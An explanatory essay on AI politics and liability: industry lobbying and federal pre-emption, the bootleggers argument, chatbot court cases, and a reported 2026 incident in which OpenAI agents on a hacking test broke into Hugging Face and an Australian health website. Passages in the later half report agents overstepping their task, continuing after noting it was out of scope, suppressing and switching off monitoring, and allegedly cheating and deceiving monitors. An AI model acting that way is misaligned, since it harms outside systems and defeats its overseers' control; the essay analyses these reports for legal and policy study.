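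By then some of the donors had lost interest. Brockman told OpenAI's staff that the super PAC had become a distraction and that he did not plan to give it a second $25 million (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Can Washington override the states?

The industry couldn't stop every state law, so it has also asked the federal government to override them, which lawyers call pre-emption. A company that sells software across America would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, and a startup with only one lawyer would have the most trouble following fifty. But if the federal government blocks the states' rules without making its own, developers have no special rules at all, which is roughly what Midha wanted.

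Congress has been reluctant to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump acted without Congress, ordering the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws he considered onerous.

The White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). He refused, attacked the AI industry's political spending while running for the state senate, and won his race in June.

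In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, proposed a statement that federal rules could implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, has consistently argued that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override such a law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). As of late November no court had ruled on the question.

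Colorado's law is a useful test of whether the people who say "regulate uses" mean it. The state passed it in 2024 to prevent discrimination when companies use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. It also put duties on developers, but it was much closer to regulating uses than SB 1047 was. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department still sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law based mainly on telling people when AI is involved.

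The main bill in Congress comes close to turning a16z's argument into law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft in June that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from putting new duties on developers to explain a model's risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still protect children and regulate businesses and people who use AI.

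After the Democrats won the House in November, Trahan proposed a change she calls "floor preemption". The federal rules would become a minimum, so states could keep stricter ones. For example, if Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, a state could still require it within three. This would protect the public better but leave companies with many of the different state rules they have been trying to escape.

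### Who gains from light regulation?

Andreessen's firm would gain a great deal. In its 2024 letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz said it had more than $35 billion in committed capital and was managing investments in nearly 100 companies developing AI. It has since raised billions more. A venture firm makes most of its money from a few companies that become worth far more than it paid, so it gains from anything that helps its companies grow quickly or saves them from a ruinous lawsuit.

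Startups have a legitimate complaint about compliance costs, because many of those costs are the same for small and large companies. Suppose an audit and the related legal work cost $2 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it on this, but a startup with $20 million would spend 10%. Midha called SB 1047 a "regressive tax" for this reason. Lawmakers can mostly avoid the problem by exempting small companies, as California and New York did.

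Open models also matter to a16z because its startups can use them without depending on a company such as OpenAI. A startup that builds on OpenAI's model pays every time a customer uses it, and OpenAI can raise the price or release a competing product. If the startup downloads an open-weight model, it pays only for computing and nobody can take the model away. A law that made developers liable for altered copies might lead companies such as Meta to stop giving models away, and many of a16z's startups would then have to pay for access to someone else's model. A16z has also invested in companies that make open models. When Midha listed the benefits of open source, he cited Mistral, a French company whose board he sat on, as an example.

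Large companies also gain from the claim. A16z owns shares in OpenAI, and in November 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz published a joint statement on AI policy with the leaders of Microsoft, favouring rules aimed at misuse. OpenAI, Google and Meta had also opposed SB 1047, as a16z had. A policy of "zero liability at the model layer" would save the most money for the owners of the biggest models.

### Baptists and bootleggers

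Andreessen says the greed is on the side of those who want regulation. In his 2023 essay he borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both liked laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, made more money when legal sellers were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws.

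In Andreessen's version, people who sincerely fear AI are the Baptists. The bootleggers are the heads of large AI companies, who want rules so expensive that startups and open-source developers can't compete. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is banking after the 2008 crisis, when reformers wanted to rein in the biggest banks, but the new rules were so costly for small banks that the biggest grew even larger.

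In June 2023, it was reasonable to suspect that large AI companies wanted regulation to keep out competitors. Sam Altman had just suggested that the government license the most powerful models, and OpenAI would have found it easier than a startup to get a licence. But the large companies haven't behaved much like that since then. Most of them fought SB 1047, and OpenAI's president became one of the main donors to Andreessen's super PAC. Anthropic fits the theory better, because it supports regulation and sells a closed model. Yet it also backed SB 53, whose strictest duties apply to Anthropic and not to startups, and a company trying to keep out competitors would be unlikely to support such a law.

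Andreessen adds that anyone who receives a salary or grants for spreading fear of AI is probably a bootlegger too. By that standard, anyone who earns money by calming that fear is also a bootlegger, including an investor in nearly 100 AI companies.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, raised a version of the bootlegger argument in September 2026. The week before, Amodei had called for AI companies to slow down deliberately, and for an antitrust exemption so they could agree to do so. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He said that when companies ask for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" together, "all of my alarm bells go off" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought they wanted barriers to protect them from new competitors.

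Antitrust law exists to stop competitors from agreeing to produce less or charge more. If the leading AI companies agreed to delay their next models, they could save billions on computing and go on selling the old ones. The agreement alone would be risky, because a startup outside it could overtake them. Regulations that kept startups out would make it safe and very profitable, so Ferguson is right to worry most about the combination.

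But companies would ask for the same two things if they sincerely feared their next models. Suppose two laboratories each want six more months for testing, but neither dares to wait because the other might release first. They need permission to agree to wait, and rules for everyone else so that a third company doesn't release a dangerous model in the meantime. Ferguson can't tell from the request alone whether the companies want a cartel or are afraid of what they are building.

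The terms of an antitrust exemption would reveal more about the companies' motives. Companies that only wanted safety should be willing to publish their agreement, let the government supervise it, and accept an end date and a ban on discussing prices. Some senators tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The administration has been hostile to the companies' request, calling it "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

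### Can a motive make a claim false?

Yandle's bootleggers made money from the Baptists' campaign, but a doctor could show that alcohol damages the liver without asking who profited from the law. In the same way, a16z would benefit from light regulation whether or not companies can control their models, and Anthropic might benefit from strict regulation whether or not AI is dangerous.

A motive is still a good reason to check what someone says, especially when nobody else can see the evidence. When a company describes the results of its own secret tests, people should trust it less if it has billions at stake. Motives matter much less when outsiders can check the claim themselves. For example, some people said SB 1047 covered startups, and anyone can read the bill to see whether it did.

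Statements are also more credible when they go against the speaker's financial interest. Martin Casado's admission that the black-box problem wasn't solved is more convincing than the original claim that it was, because the admission weakened his firm's case. But people with something to sell are sometimes right. IBM had a commercial reason to say that its computers only followed instructions, and this was mostly true of the payroll machines it sold in the 1950s.

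## If AI is only a tool, who answers for the harm it does?

A man who breaks his neighbour's window with a hammer has to pay for it. If the hammer's head flies off during normal use and breaks the window, the maker may have to pay instead. People who call AI a tool usually have the first case in mind, where the user is responsible. But Andreessen and Huang also say that people control AI, and a company that fully controlled its product would have few excuses when the product did harm. The same claim therefore gives someone harmed by AI a reason to sue the user and a reason to sue the company.

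### What companies have told the courts

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, so the airline refused to pay, and Moffatt took it to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

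Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) quotes the ruling, in which the tribunal complained that the airline never explained why and said it was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase is the tribunal's summary, so the airline may not have put it so baldly. The argument would probably have failed for a human employee too, because companies generally answer for what their staff tell customers. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, according to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot, not me*.

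OpenAI did better in Georgia the next year. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrongly told him that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued for defamation. OpenAI described ChatGPT as "a private drafting tool" and pointed to terms that make users responsible for what the chatbot writes, according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v OpenAI*. The company also relied on its warnings, one of which appeared just below the box where Riehl typed his questions.

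OpenAI told the court almost the opposite of what Andreessen tells the public about control. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) cites an expert who called it "nearly impossible to predict and prevent" every such error and said it was "not technically feasible" for the company to monitor whether its model's answers were accurate. The memorandum also argues that the result should be the same as for a newspaper, a book or a blog. But a newspaper editor can read a story before printing it, and the expert's point was that nobody at OpenAI could do the same with the model's answers.

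*One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) explains that the court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 for three independent reasons. Riehl had seen the warnings and hadn't believed the answer, so it didn't damage his opinion of Walters. Walters had no evidence that OpenAI was careless or had ignored the truth. He also admitted that he had lost nothing. He argued that releasing a model known to make things up was negligent, but the court replied that this would make developers liable for every mistake, however careful they had been.

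In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman thought the defamation case against OpenAI was too weak to settle much. He noted that if warnings are enough to defeat a claim, there is little point in bringing similar ones. He also noted that the court judged OpenAI partly by the normal practice of its industry, which OpenAI largely sets.

A warning best protects a company against claims from people who have read it. If Riehl had believed the story and repeated it, Walters would have been harmed by an error that OpenAI had warned only Riehl about. A notice on ChatGPT's screen does even less for a company that OpenAI's agents attack.

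Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. In Florida, Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following a long attachment to one of these chatbots. The companies tried a different defence, arguing that the First Amendment protects the chatbots' words as speech.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway said the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit*). Defending a chatbot's output as speech was awkward because speech normally has a speaker. If the speaker was the company, it would be hard to call the words somebody else's responsibility, and if it was the chatbot, it would be hard to call the chatbot only a tool. Conway did let the company rely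 on its users' right to receive the words, whoever the speaker was (Cheddar, *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*).

Her ruling was narrower than some headlines suggested. She said only that she wasn't prepared to call the output speech "at this stage". Goldman stresses that qualification in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. She let most of the claims go ahead, including wrongful death, and dismissed a claim of intentionally causing distress (Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025)). The case later settled, so no appeals court ruled on whether a chatbot's words are speech.

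Many more lawsuits have followed. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other things (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The state also seeks to hold Altman personally liable. Eight more states sued in October, in separate but coordinated cases (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

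In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the lawsuit, saying it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Toolmakers usually make this argument, and it is fair if the tool played no part in the decision, but the woman says ChatGPT did.

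### Ferguson's hammer

In 2024 the FTC took action against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that the FTC needed proof of substantial harm that people couldn't avoid, and that it shouldn't penalise the developer of a general-purpose tool because customers might use it to deceive. Ferguson later became chairman, and under him the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr at the end of 2025, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*.

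On 25 September 2026, at a Reuters event in Texas, an interviewer asked Ferguson about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government health website. He answered that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks, "what do we do about the tool?" He promised to resist "anthropomorphizing" AI (talking about it as if it were human) and rejected the idea that agents "break loose" or have desires of their own. He said that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct" (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*).

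Ferguson applied much the same principle, that whoever uses the tool is to blame, both when he seemed to protect developers and when he later seemed to threaten them. Rytr's customers would have posted the fake reviews, whereas OpenAI was running its own agents when they attacked Hugging Face. That made OpenAI the user as well as the maker, and calling AI a tool doesn't protect a company in that position.

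The principle works less well when the maker and the user are different. Suppose a small travel agency rents an AI agent to collect hotel prices, and the agent breaks into a hotel's database after its website blocks it. The travel agency was using the tool, but it only asked for prices and had no way to test the agent properly. The developer may have known for months that its agents sometimes broke into systems when they were blocked.

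Ferguson was also wrong about some of the facts. He said the audit trails, which record what agents were told and did, would show that the agents "were instructed to go do things and they did it". OpenAI did tell its agents to take a hacking test, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. If companies had to answer only for what they instructed, OpenAI could avoid responsibility for the attack by showing the court its instructions. Ferguson would have a better argument if he said a company must answer for what its agents do, whether or not it told them to do it.

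Five days later, a senior official announced that the FTC would demand information and testimony from executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* described this as the first official American enforcement action to examine rogue agents. The investigation also covers METR, which had looked into incidents for Anthropic and OpenAI. Ferguson wants to try existing laws before asking for new ones. The FTC can already sue over unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has used this power against companies that didn't take reasonable care of their customers' data.

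The FTC can also act when a company breaks a public promise. On 29 September, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House, which President Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan expects the FTC to enforce them. The commitments may therefore be legally binding in practice, since a company that advertises a precaution and doesn't take it may be deceiving its customers.

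### Is "rogue AI" an excuse?

Several critics on the other side of politics from Ferguson agree with him about language. The journalist Eoin Higgins argues in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (2026) that AI can't think for itself or act independently, and that calling an agent "rogue" helps companies such as OpenAI avoid blame. He says the word implies that the agent decided to do something forbidden, whereas OpenAI doesn't seem to have forbidden its agents to hack outside servers. In the Australian case, they were doing fairly dull research and turned to hacking when they couldn't get the data. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable makes a similar complaint in *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (Collins, 2026).

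Higgins is right that a company shouldn't be able to blame its software when the company failed to build safeguards. But his remedy, telling agents not to hack, assumes that they will obey. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had noted that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) writes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

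Both Higgins and Ferguson seem to assume that if an agent acted on its own, its owner would be less to blame. That isn't true of other things people own. If a tiger gets out of a zoo, the zoo can't excuse itself by saying that the tiger chose to leave. People expect zoos to have good fences because they know tigers have desires. Similarly, a company that believes its agents might break loose has more reason to contain them than one that thinks they are only tools.

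So people can hold companies responsible without settling whether AI wants anything. They also don't have to play down what the agents did. Doing that would be a mistake if it led engineers to look only for bad instructions and ignore bad training.

### Who intended the break-in?

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the OpenAI incident. He said the result would read like an indictment with a confession in it. But OpenAI's agents aren't employees, which makes a prosecution much harder.

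The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally enter a computer without permission. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. A person who did what the agents did would almost certainly face charges, but no human at OpenAI asked for or suggested the attack. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson he wouldn't consider a charge under current law.

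Calling AI a tool makes this problem worse, because a tool can't have criminal intent. If none of the people involved had it either, harm has been done but there is no criminal. Sokhansanj (2026) also says in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human meant to break in, and that Congress may need to act.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI, told Johnson that only the first company this happened to could say it didn't know its agents might hack someone. He thinks that carrying on after a second, third or fourth case is at least "knowing". His argument has some force, but a company that knows its agents sometimes break into computers still doesn't intend any particular break-in. Ignoring a known, serious risk is closer to what lawyers call recklessness.

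Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, wants to use that standard. According to Roll Call, he plans a bill that would make companies liable for recklessly designing agents and users liable for recklessly deploying them. It would also make clear that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies or users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. The recklessness standard would help the travel agency, which acted reasonably with the information it had.

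On 29 September, a campaign group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group is asking for a court order against unauthorised access, but no money. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit", though it accepts that the breach was serious (Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

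Companies often have to pay for harm their employees cause at work, even when no manager wanted it. They can sometimes avoid liability if the employee acted for private reasons. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the supermarket chain Morrisons wasn't liable for an auditor who leaked the payroll details of about 100,000 colleagues because of a grudge. If courts ever applied these rules to AI agents, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that its agents acted for private reasons, because they were trying to do well on OpenAI's test the whole time.

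### Fault without intent

Ohm told the senators that victims could already use state laws on negligence and product liability. Neither requires intent to harm. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message has to pay, even though he didn't mean to hit the cyclist.

To win a negligence case, a victim must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her a loss. A famous American case about what counts as reasonable care concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour in 1944 and sank, while the man who should have been looking after it was away. In his 1947 ruling, Judge Learned Hand said that an owner is careless if

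B < P × L

where B is the burden, or cost, of a precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss the accident would cause. Suppose a company could isolate a hacking test properly for $2 million, and that without this there is a 5% chance of a break-in that does $100 million of damage. The expected loss is 0.05 × $100 million, or $5 million, so the company ought to spend the $2 million. The formula has no place for what the barge, or the agent, was trying to do.

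In practice people argue about P. A company can say that nobody could have foreseen what its agents would do, much as OpenAI's expert said about ChatGPT's mistakes. But a company can know that a model might misbehave without knowing exactly how. If it tells one court that its models are impossible to predict, it will have trouble convincing another that it saw no need for stronger safeguards.

A company may also point out that its competitors take no more care than it does. Hand rejected this defense in 1932, in a case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast, and few other tugs had them. He held the owners responsible anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. His ruling is a partial answer to Goldman's worry that OpenAI sets its own standard.

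Product liability is based on a defect in the product rather than the maker's conduct. Someone hurt by an exploding bottle doesn't have to show that the bottler was careless, only that the bottle was defective when it left the factory and that the defect caused the injury. If the complaint is about the design, courts often ask whether the maker could have used a safer one at a reasonable cost.

This suits a chatbot that harms its user better than it suits the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI hadn't sold the agents to anyone. American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. Conway let Garcia's claims proceed only so far as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Hawley said of agents at the hearing, "At the end of the day, they're a product". He and Senator Dick Durbin have introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply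 product liability law to AI systems (Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*). In the European Union, a 2024 directive counts software, including AI, as a product and is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026.

Ohm wants Congress to go further and adopt strict liability for agents that kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. The developer would then have to pay even if it had been careful, as the owner of an escaped tiger usually does. Victims would no longer have to show what a careful developer would have done, which Walters failed to do and which is hard for anyone outside the industry. The objection, which the court in Georgia raised, is that a developer can't avoid liability however careful it is. That is a strong argument against strict liability for every wrong answer from a chatbot. It is much weaker for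 deaths and damaged power stations, because a developer that can't prevent those at a cost it is willing to bear probably shouldn't be running the agent.

### California's case against OpenAI

Victims can usually recover only what they have lost, and in the Hugging Face attack that may not be much. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A lawsuit over those losses wouldn't do much to prevent a worse attack, but a state can ask for more than compensation.

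California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about safety. According to his complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, part of his case concerns what the company told the public, and doesn't depend on what the agents did at Hugging Face or why.

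Bonta relies on two laws. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights a whole community shares, traditionally through acts such as blocking a road or fouling a river. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

He also wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a court counted 80 incidents, the total would be 80 × $2,500 × 2, or $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it counted every customer OpenAI had misled, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. The court orders may still matter more, because a fine wouldn't by itself improve the sandbox.

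Bonta, unlike Ferguson, is willing to describe agents as if they were human. He accuses OpenAI of building models that cheat, hide their misbehaviour and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. Although the two officials describe the same agents in nearly opposite ways, both blame the company.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit seems to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with Bonta's office. Other companies have certainly had similar incidents, so he has a point about fairness. His defence resembles the tugboat owners' argument. It is also striking for an AI company to say that every major laboratory has found the same problem, if people are supposed to have AI completely under control.

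### Laws against AI personhood

Some legislators want to stop companies from blaming AI for harm. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies legal personhood to AI, and North Dakota and Utah did the same over the next two years. Utah's law also denies personhood to lakes, plants, the weather and objects in space. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further, declaring that AI isn't sentient and can't own property, run a company or marry. It would make owners and users responsible for harm and leave developers liable for defective designs.

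A legal person is anything that can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. It doesn't have to be conscious, and most companies are legal persons. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. The next year, more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the EU never adopted it.

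The main argument against legal personhood for AI is that it could let companies avoid paying for harm. Suppose a company registers its agent as a legal person, and the agent causes $10 million of damage. The victim sues the agent and wins, but the agent has no money. Businesses already use subsidiaries this way, and an AI person would be cheaper to set up because it needs no directors. Supporters of personhood could reply that the law might require each AI to carry insurance, as it does for cars. That would pay the victims, but requiring the company to carry the insurance would too, and would still give the company a reason to be careful.

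A law that refuses to treat AI as a person keeps responsibility with people but doesn't settle which people are responsible. It rules out Air Canada's apparent suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, though the tribunal rejected that without such a law. Under such a law, the travel agency and the developer could still blame each other for the hotel's losses.

California has a more useful law, which took effect in January 2026. In a civil case, people who developed, modified or used an AI can't argue in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously, even if it did. Defendants may still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was more at fault, so a court would have to look at what the developer knew about its agent and what the travel agency asked the agent to do.

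## How alike are the reassurances of the 1950s and the 2020s?

Nobody sued IBM in the 1950s because one of its computers had broken into another company. Its machines couldn't have done that, and IBM mostly talked to the public about office work. Its message that computers only follow orders still sounds a lot like Andreessen's claim that people own and control AI. The circumstances were quite different:

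| | 1950s | 2020s |
|---|---|---|
| Who reassures | Companies that make and rent out computers, above all IBM | An investor, a chip maker and some AI companies |
| Main audience | Managers who might order a computer, and their staff | Legislators, voters and customers |
| Main fear they answer | Losing a job to a machine | Losing control of a machine |
| The machine | Follows instructions that people wrote | Depends mostly on weights that training set |
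| Makers who warn | Hardly any | Several, including the heads of leading laboratories |
| Law at stake | A monopoly suit against IBM | State and federal bills about AI models |

IBM was talking mainly to its customers, and the monopoly suit it settled in 1956 was about its business practices, not what a computer might do. Andreessen is talking to legislators at least as much as to customers. A senator who believes that people already control AI has less reason to vote for audits or an off switch, so the reassurance now has a political use that it mostly lacked in the 1950s.

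The machines differ even more. IBM unveiled the SSEC, a giant calculator, in 1948. A typical command, according to da Cruz (2003), was to take a number from one memory unit, multiply it by the number in another, drop some digits and put the answer in a third. A person had written every such command. Samuel's checkers program, which worked out its own weights, was a research project that had to compete for computer time, whereas today the companies' products are programs that learn.

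The fears overlap more than the table suggests, because some people in the 1950s worried about thinking machines and people today also worry about their jobs. But not all of today's executives try to calm the fear about jobs. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. Thomas Watson Jr. would probably not have said that about the machines IBM was renting to offices.

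### Makers who warn

On 30 May 2023, a week before Andreessen published his essay, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed it. So Andreessen was contradicting some of the best-known people in his industry. Jack Clark later contradicted Andreessen by calling AI a creature.

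Nothing like this happened in the 1950s. The best-known warnings came from Norbert Wiener, a university professor outside the computer industry. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) describes how Wiener contrasted the machines of his day with those of Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist who had imagined machines ruling people. Wiener thought that by 1960 machines could think and communicate to some degree, which made them more effective and more dangerous. Arthur Samuel at IBM wrote the reply. Edmund Berkeley, whose 1949 book popularised the phrase "giant brains", came closest to being an insider who warned, but he was mainly an enthusiast.

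Self-interest explains fairly easily why IBM played down its computers, since it wanted to rent them out. It explains the present dispute less neatly, because companies that sell similar products say opposite things about them. The public now has an advantage that readers of *Time* didn't have in 1955, because people who have worked on the machines argue publicly on both sides, and each side has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

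AI makers who warn about the technology also offer reassurance, though. Anthropic has to persuade a hospital or a bank that Claude is safe enough to use this year, even while Clark and Amodei say they are worried about what comes next. These makers say they are being careful, which is a more modest claim than saying that AI can't want anything. It is also harder for an outsider to check than a claim about what AI is made of.

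### The computer in the window

Computer makers wanted people to be impressed as well as calm. After IBM's engineers finished testing the SSEC at the end of 1947, Thomas Watson Sr. told them to take it apart and reassemble it on the ground floor of the company's Madison Avenue headquarters. Passers-by could see its flashing lights through large windows, and many stopped to stare, according to Infostory's *How Steve Jobs and Thomas Watson Sr. Sold AI to the Public*.

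Watson asked for some black columns to be removed before the opening because they spoiled the view. The columns held up the building, so IBM erased them from the brochure photograph instead. Da Cruz credits the display with inspiring a generation of cartoonists, who drew computers as walls of dials, lights and spinning tape.

IBM's history of the machine, *The Selective Sequence Electronic Calculator*, shows Watson both boasting about it and reassuring people. A plaque in his name said that the SSEC would help scientists explore "the outermost reaches of time, space and physical conditions". He also called it "a small tool" for great scientists, and was careful to say that it would save time and not replace anyone. IBM sent more than 750 press packets to outlets that it says reached almost 200 million people. The United States then had fewer than 150 million people, so the figure presumably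 counts many of them more than once.

Journalists remembered the boast better than the reassurance. They wondered whether the "electronic brain" would make mathematicians "as obsolete as the dodo bird". Alma Dettinger, a New York radio presenter, said that people would soon "have nothing to do at all". IBM's shop window had helped to spread this fear, and the company spent much of the next decade trying to calm it.

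On 4 November 1952, CBS used Remington Rand's Univac computer to forecast the presidential election on live television. KASU (2012) described this as "a bit of a gimmick" for CBS, but the journalism scholar Ira Chinoy told the station that the computer's makers knew a failure might set back their young industry. The computer was in Philadelphia. In the New York studio, the reporter Charles Collingwood sat at a dummy console with lights that were made to blink by Christmas tree switches, according to IEEE-USA InSight.

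The forecasting method was simple enough to explain to a viewer. The program compared the early returns from each place with the result predicted from past elections there, then adjusted the predictions for places still counting, on the assumption that they would differ in the same way. If Eisenhower was doing 5 points better than predicted wherever votes had come in, the program would add roughly 5 points to his predicted share elsewhere.

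Fairly early in the evening, Univac forecast a landslide for Eisenhower. The polls had suggested a close race, so the programmers decided it was too risky to announce. At 10:30 viewers heard a milder forecast, of 28 states to 20. An hour later it was 24 states each, with Eisenhower barely ahead, and by 11:45 the odds on him were 100 to 1. He won 442 electoral votes to 89. After midnight Arthur Draper of Remington Rand apologised on air: "It was right. We were wrong. Next year we'll believe it." (Bochannek (2012), in *Have you got a prediction for us, UNIVAC?*, quotes the full statement.)

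This advertised the computer better than a correct forecast at nine o'clock would have, because it made the computer look wiser than the experts. Remington Rand ran a publicity campaign that helped spread the story, according to the Computer History Museum's *Election Night 1952*. Chinoy concludes in *Battle of the Brains* (2010) that the broadcasters used computers mainly to attract attention, and that people still did most of the analysis that night.

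"Univac" became another word for computer, but Remington Rand installed fewer than 50 Univacs, and IBM had more than 60% of the computer business by the end of the decade (Minnesota Computing History's *IBM in the Computer Era*). The boasting continued, and Martin found that in 1961 the president of Remington Rand, Dause Bibby, repeated a saying that one top American physicist with one of the fastest new computers could out-produce 1,000 Russian engineers.

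AI executives go much further. In June 2025, two years after he told senators to think of GPT-4 as a tool, Altman wrote in "The Gentle Singularity" that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. He added that ChatGPT was in some sense already more powerful than any human who had ever lived. The next month, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight". Suleyman promised that Microsoft would both build a superintelligence and keep it subordinate.

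Watson was boasting about a machine that anyone on Madison Avenue could look at. Altman and Zuckerberg were mostly describing machines that didn't exist yet, so nobody could check whether the machines would follow instructions.

### Can a machine be brilliant and obedient?

Jacobs accuses Andreessen of a bait and switch for praising AI's mind in one place and calling it mere code in another. But calling a machine both brilliant and obedient isn't necessarily a contradiction, because "brilliant" describes how much it can do and "obedient" describes whether it does what people intend. A concert pianist can play far better than the conductor and still follow the conductor's tempo. The SSEC was very good at arithmetic and, when its parts worked, did exactly the arithmetic its programmers had written down.

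The first quality can make the second harder to check. To find one position of the moon, the SSEC did about 11,000 additions and subtractions, 9,000 multiplications and 2,000 table look-ups, which took seven minutes. A person who spent a minute on each of those 22,000 steps would need about 367 hours, or nine working weeks. An astronomer who doubted the machine could still have checked one position this way and then trusted the same instructions for the rest. A true superintelligence would often give answers that no person could work out, and no written instructions would show how it had reached them.

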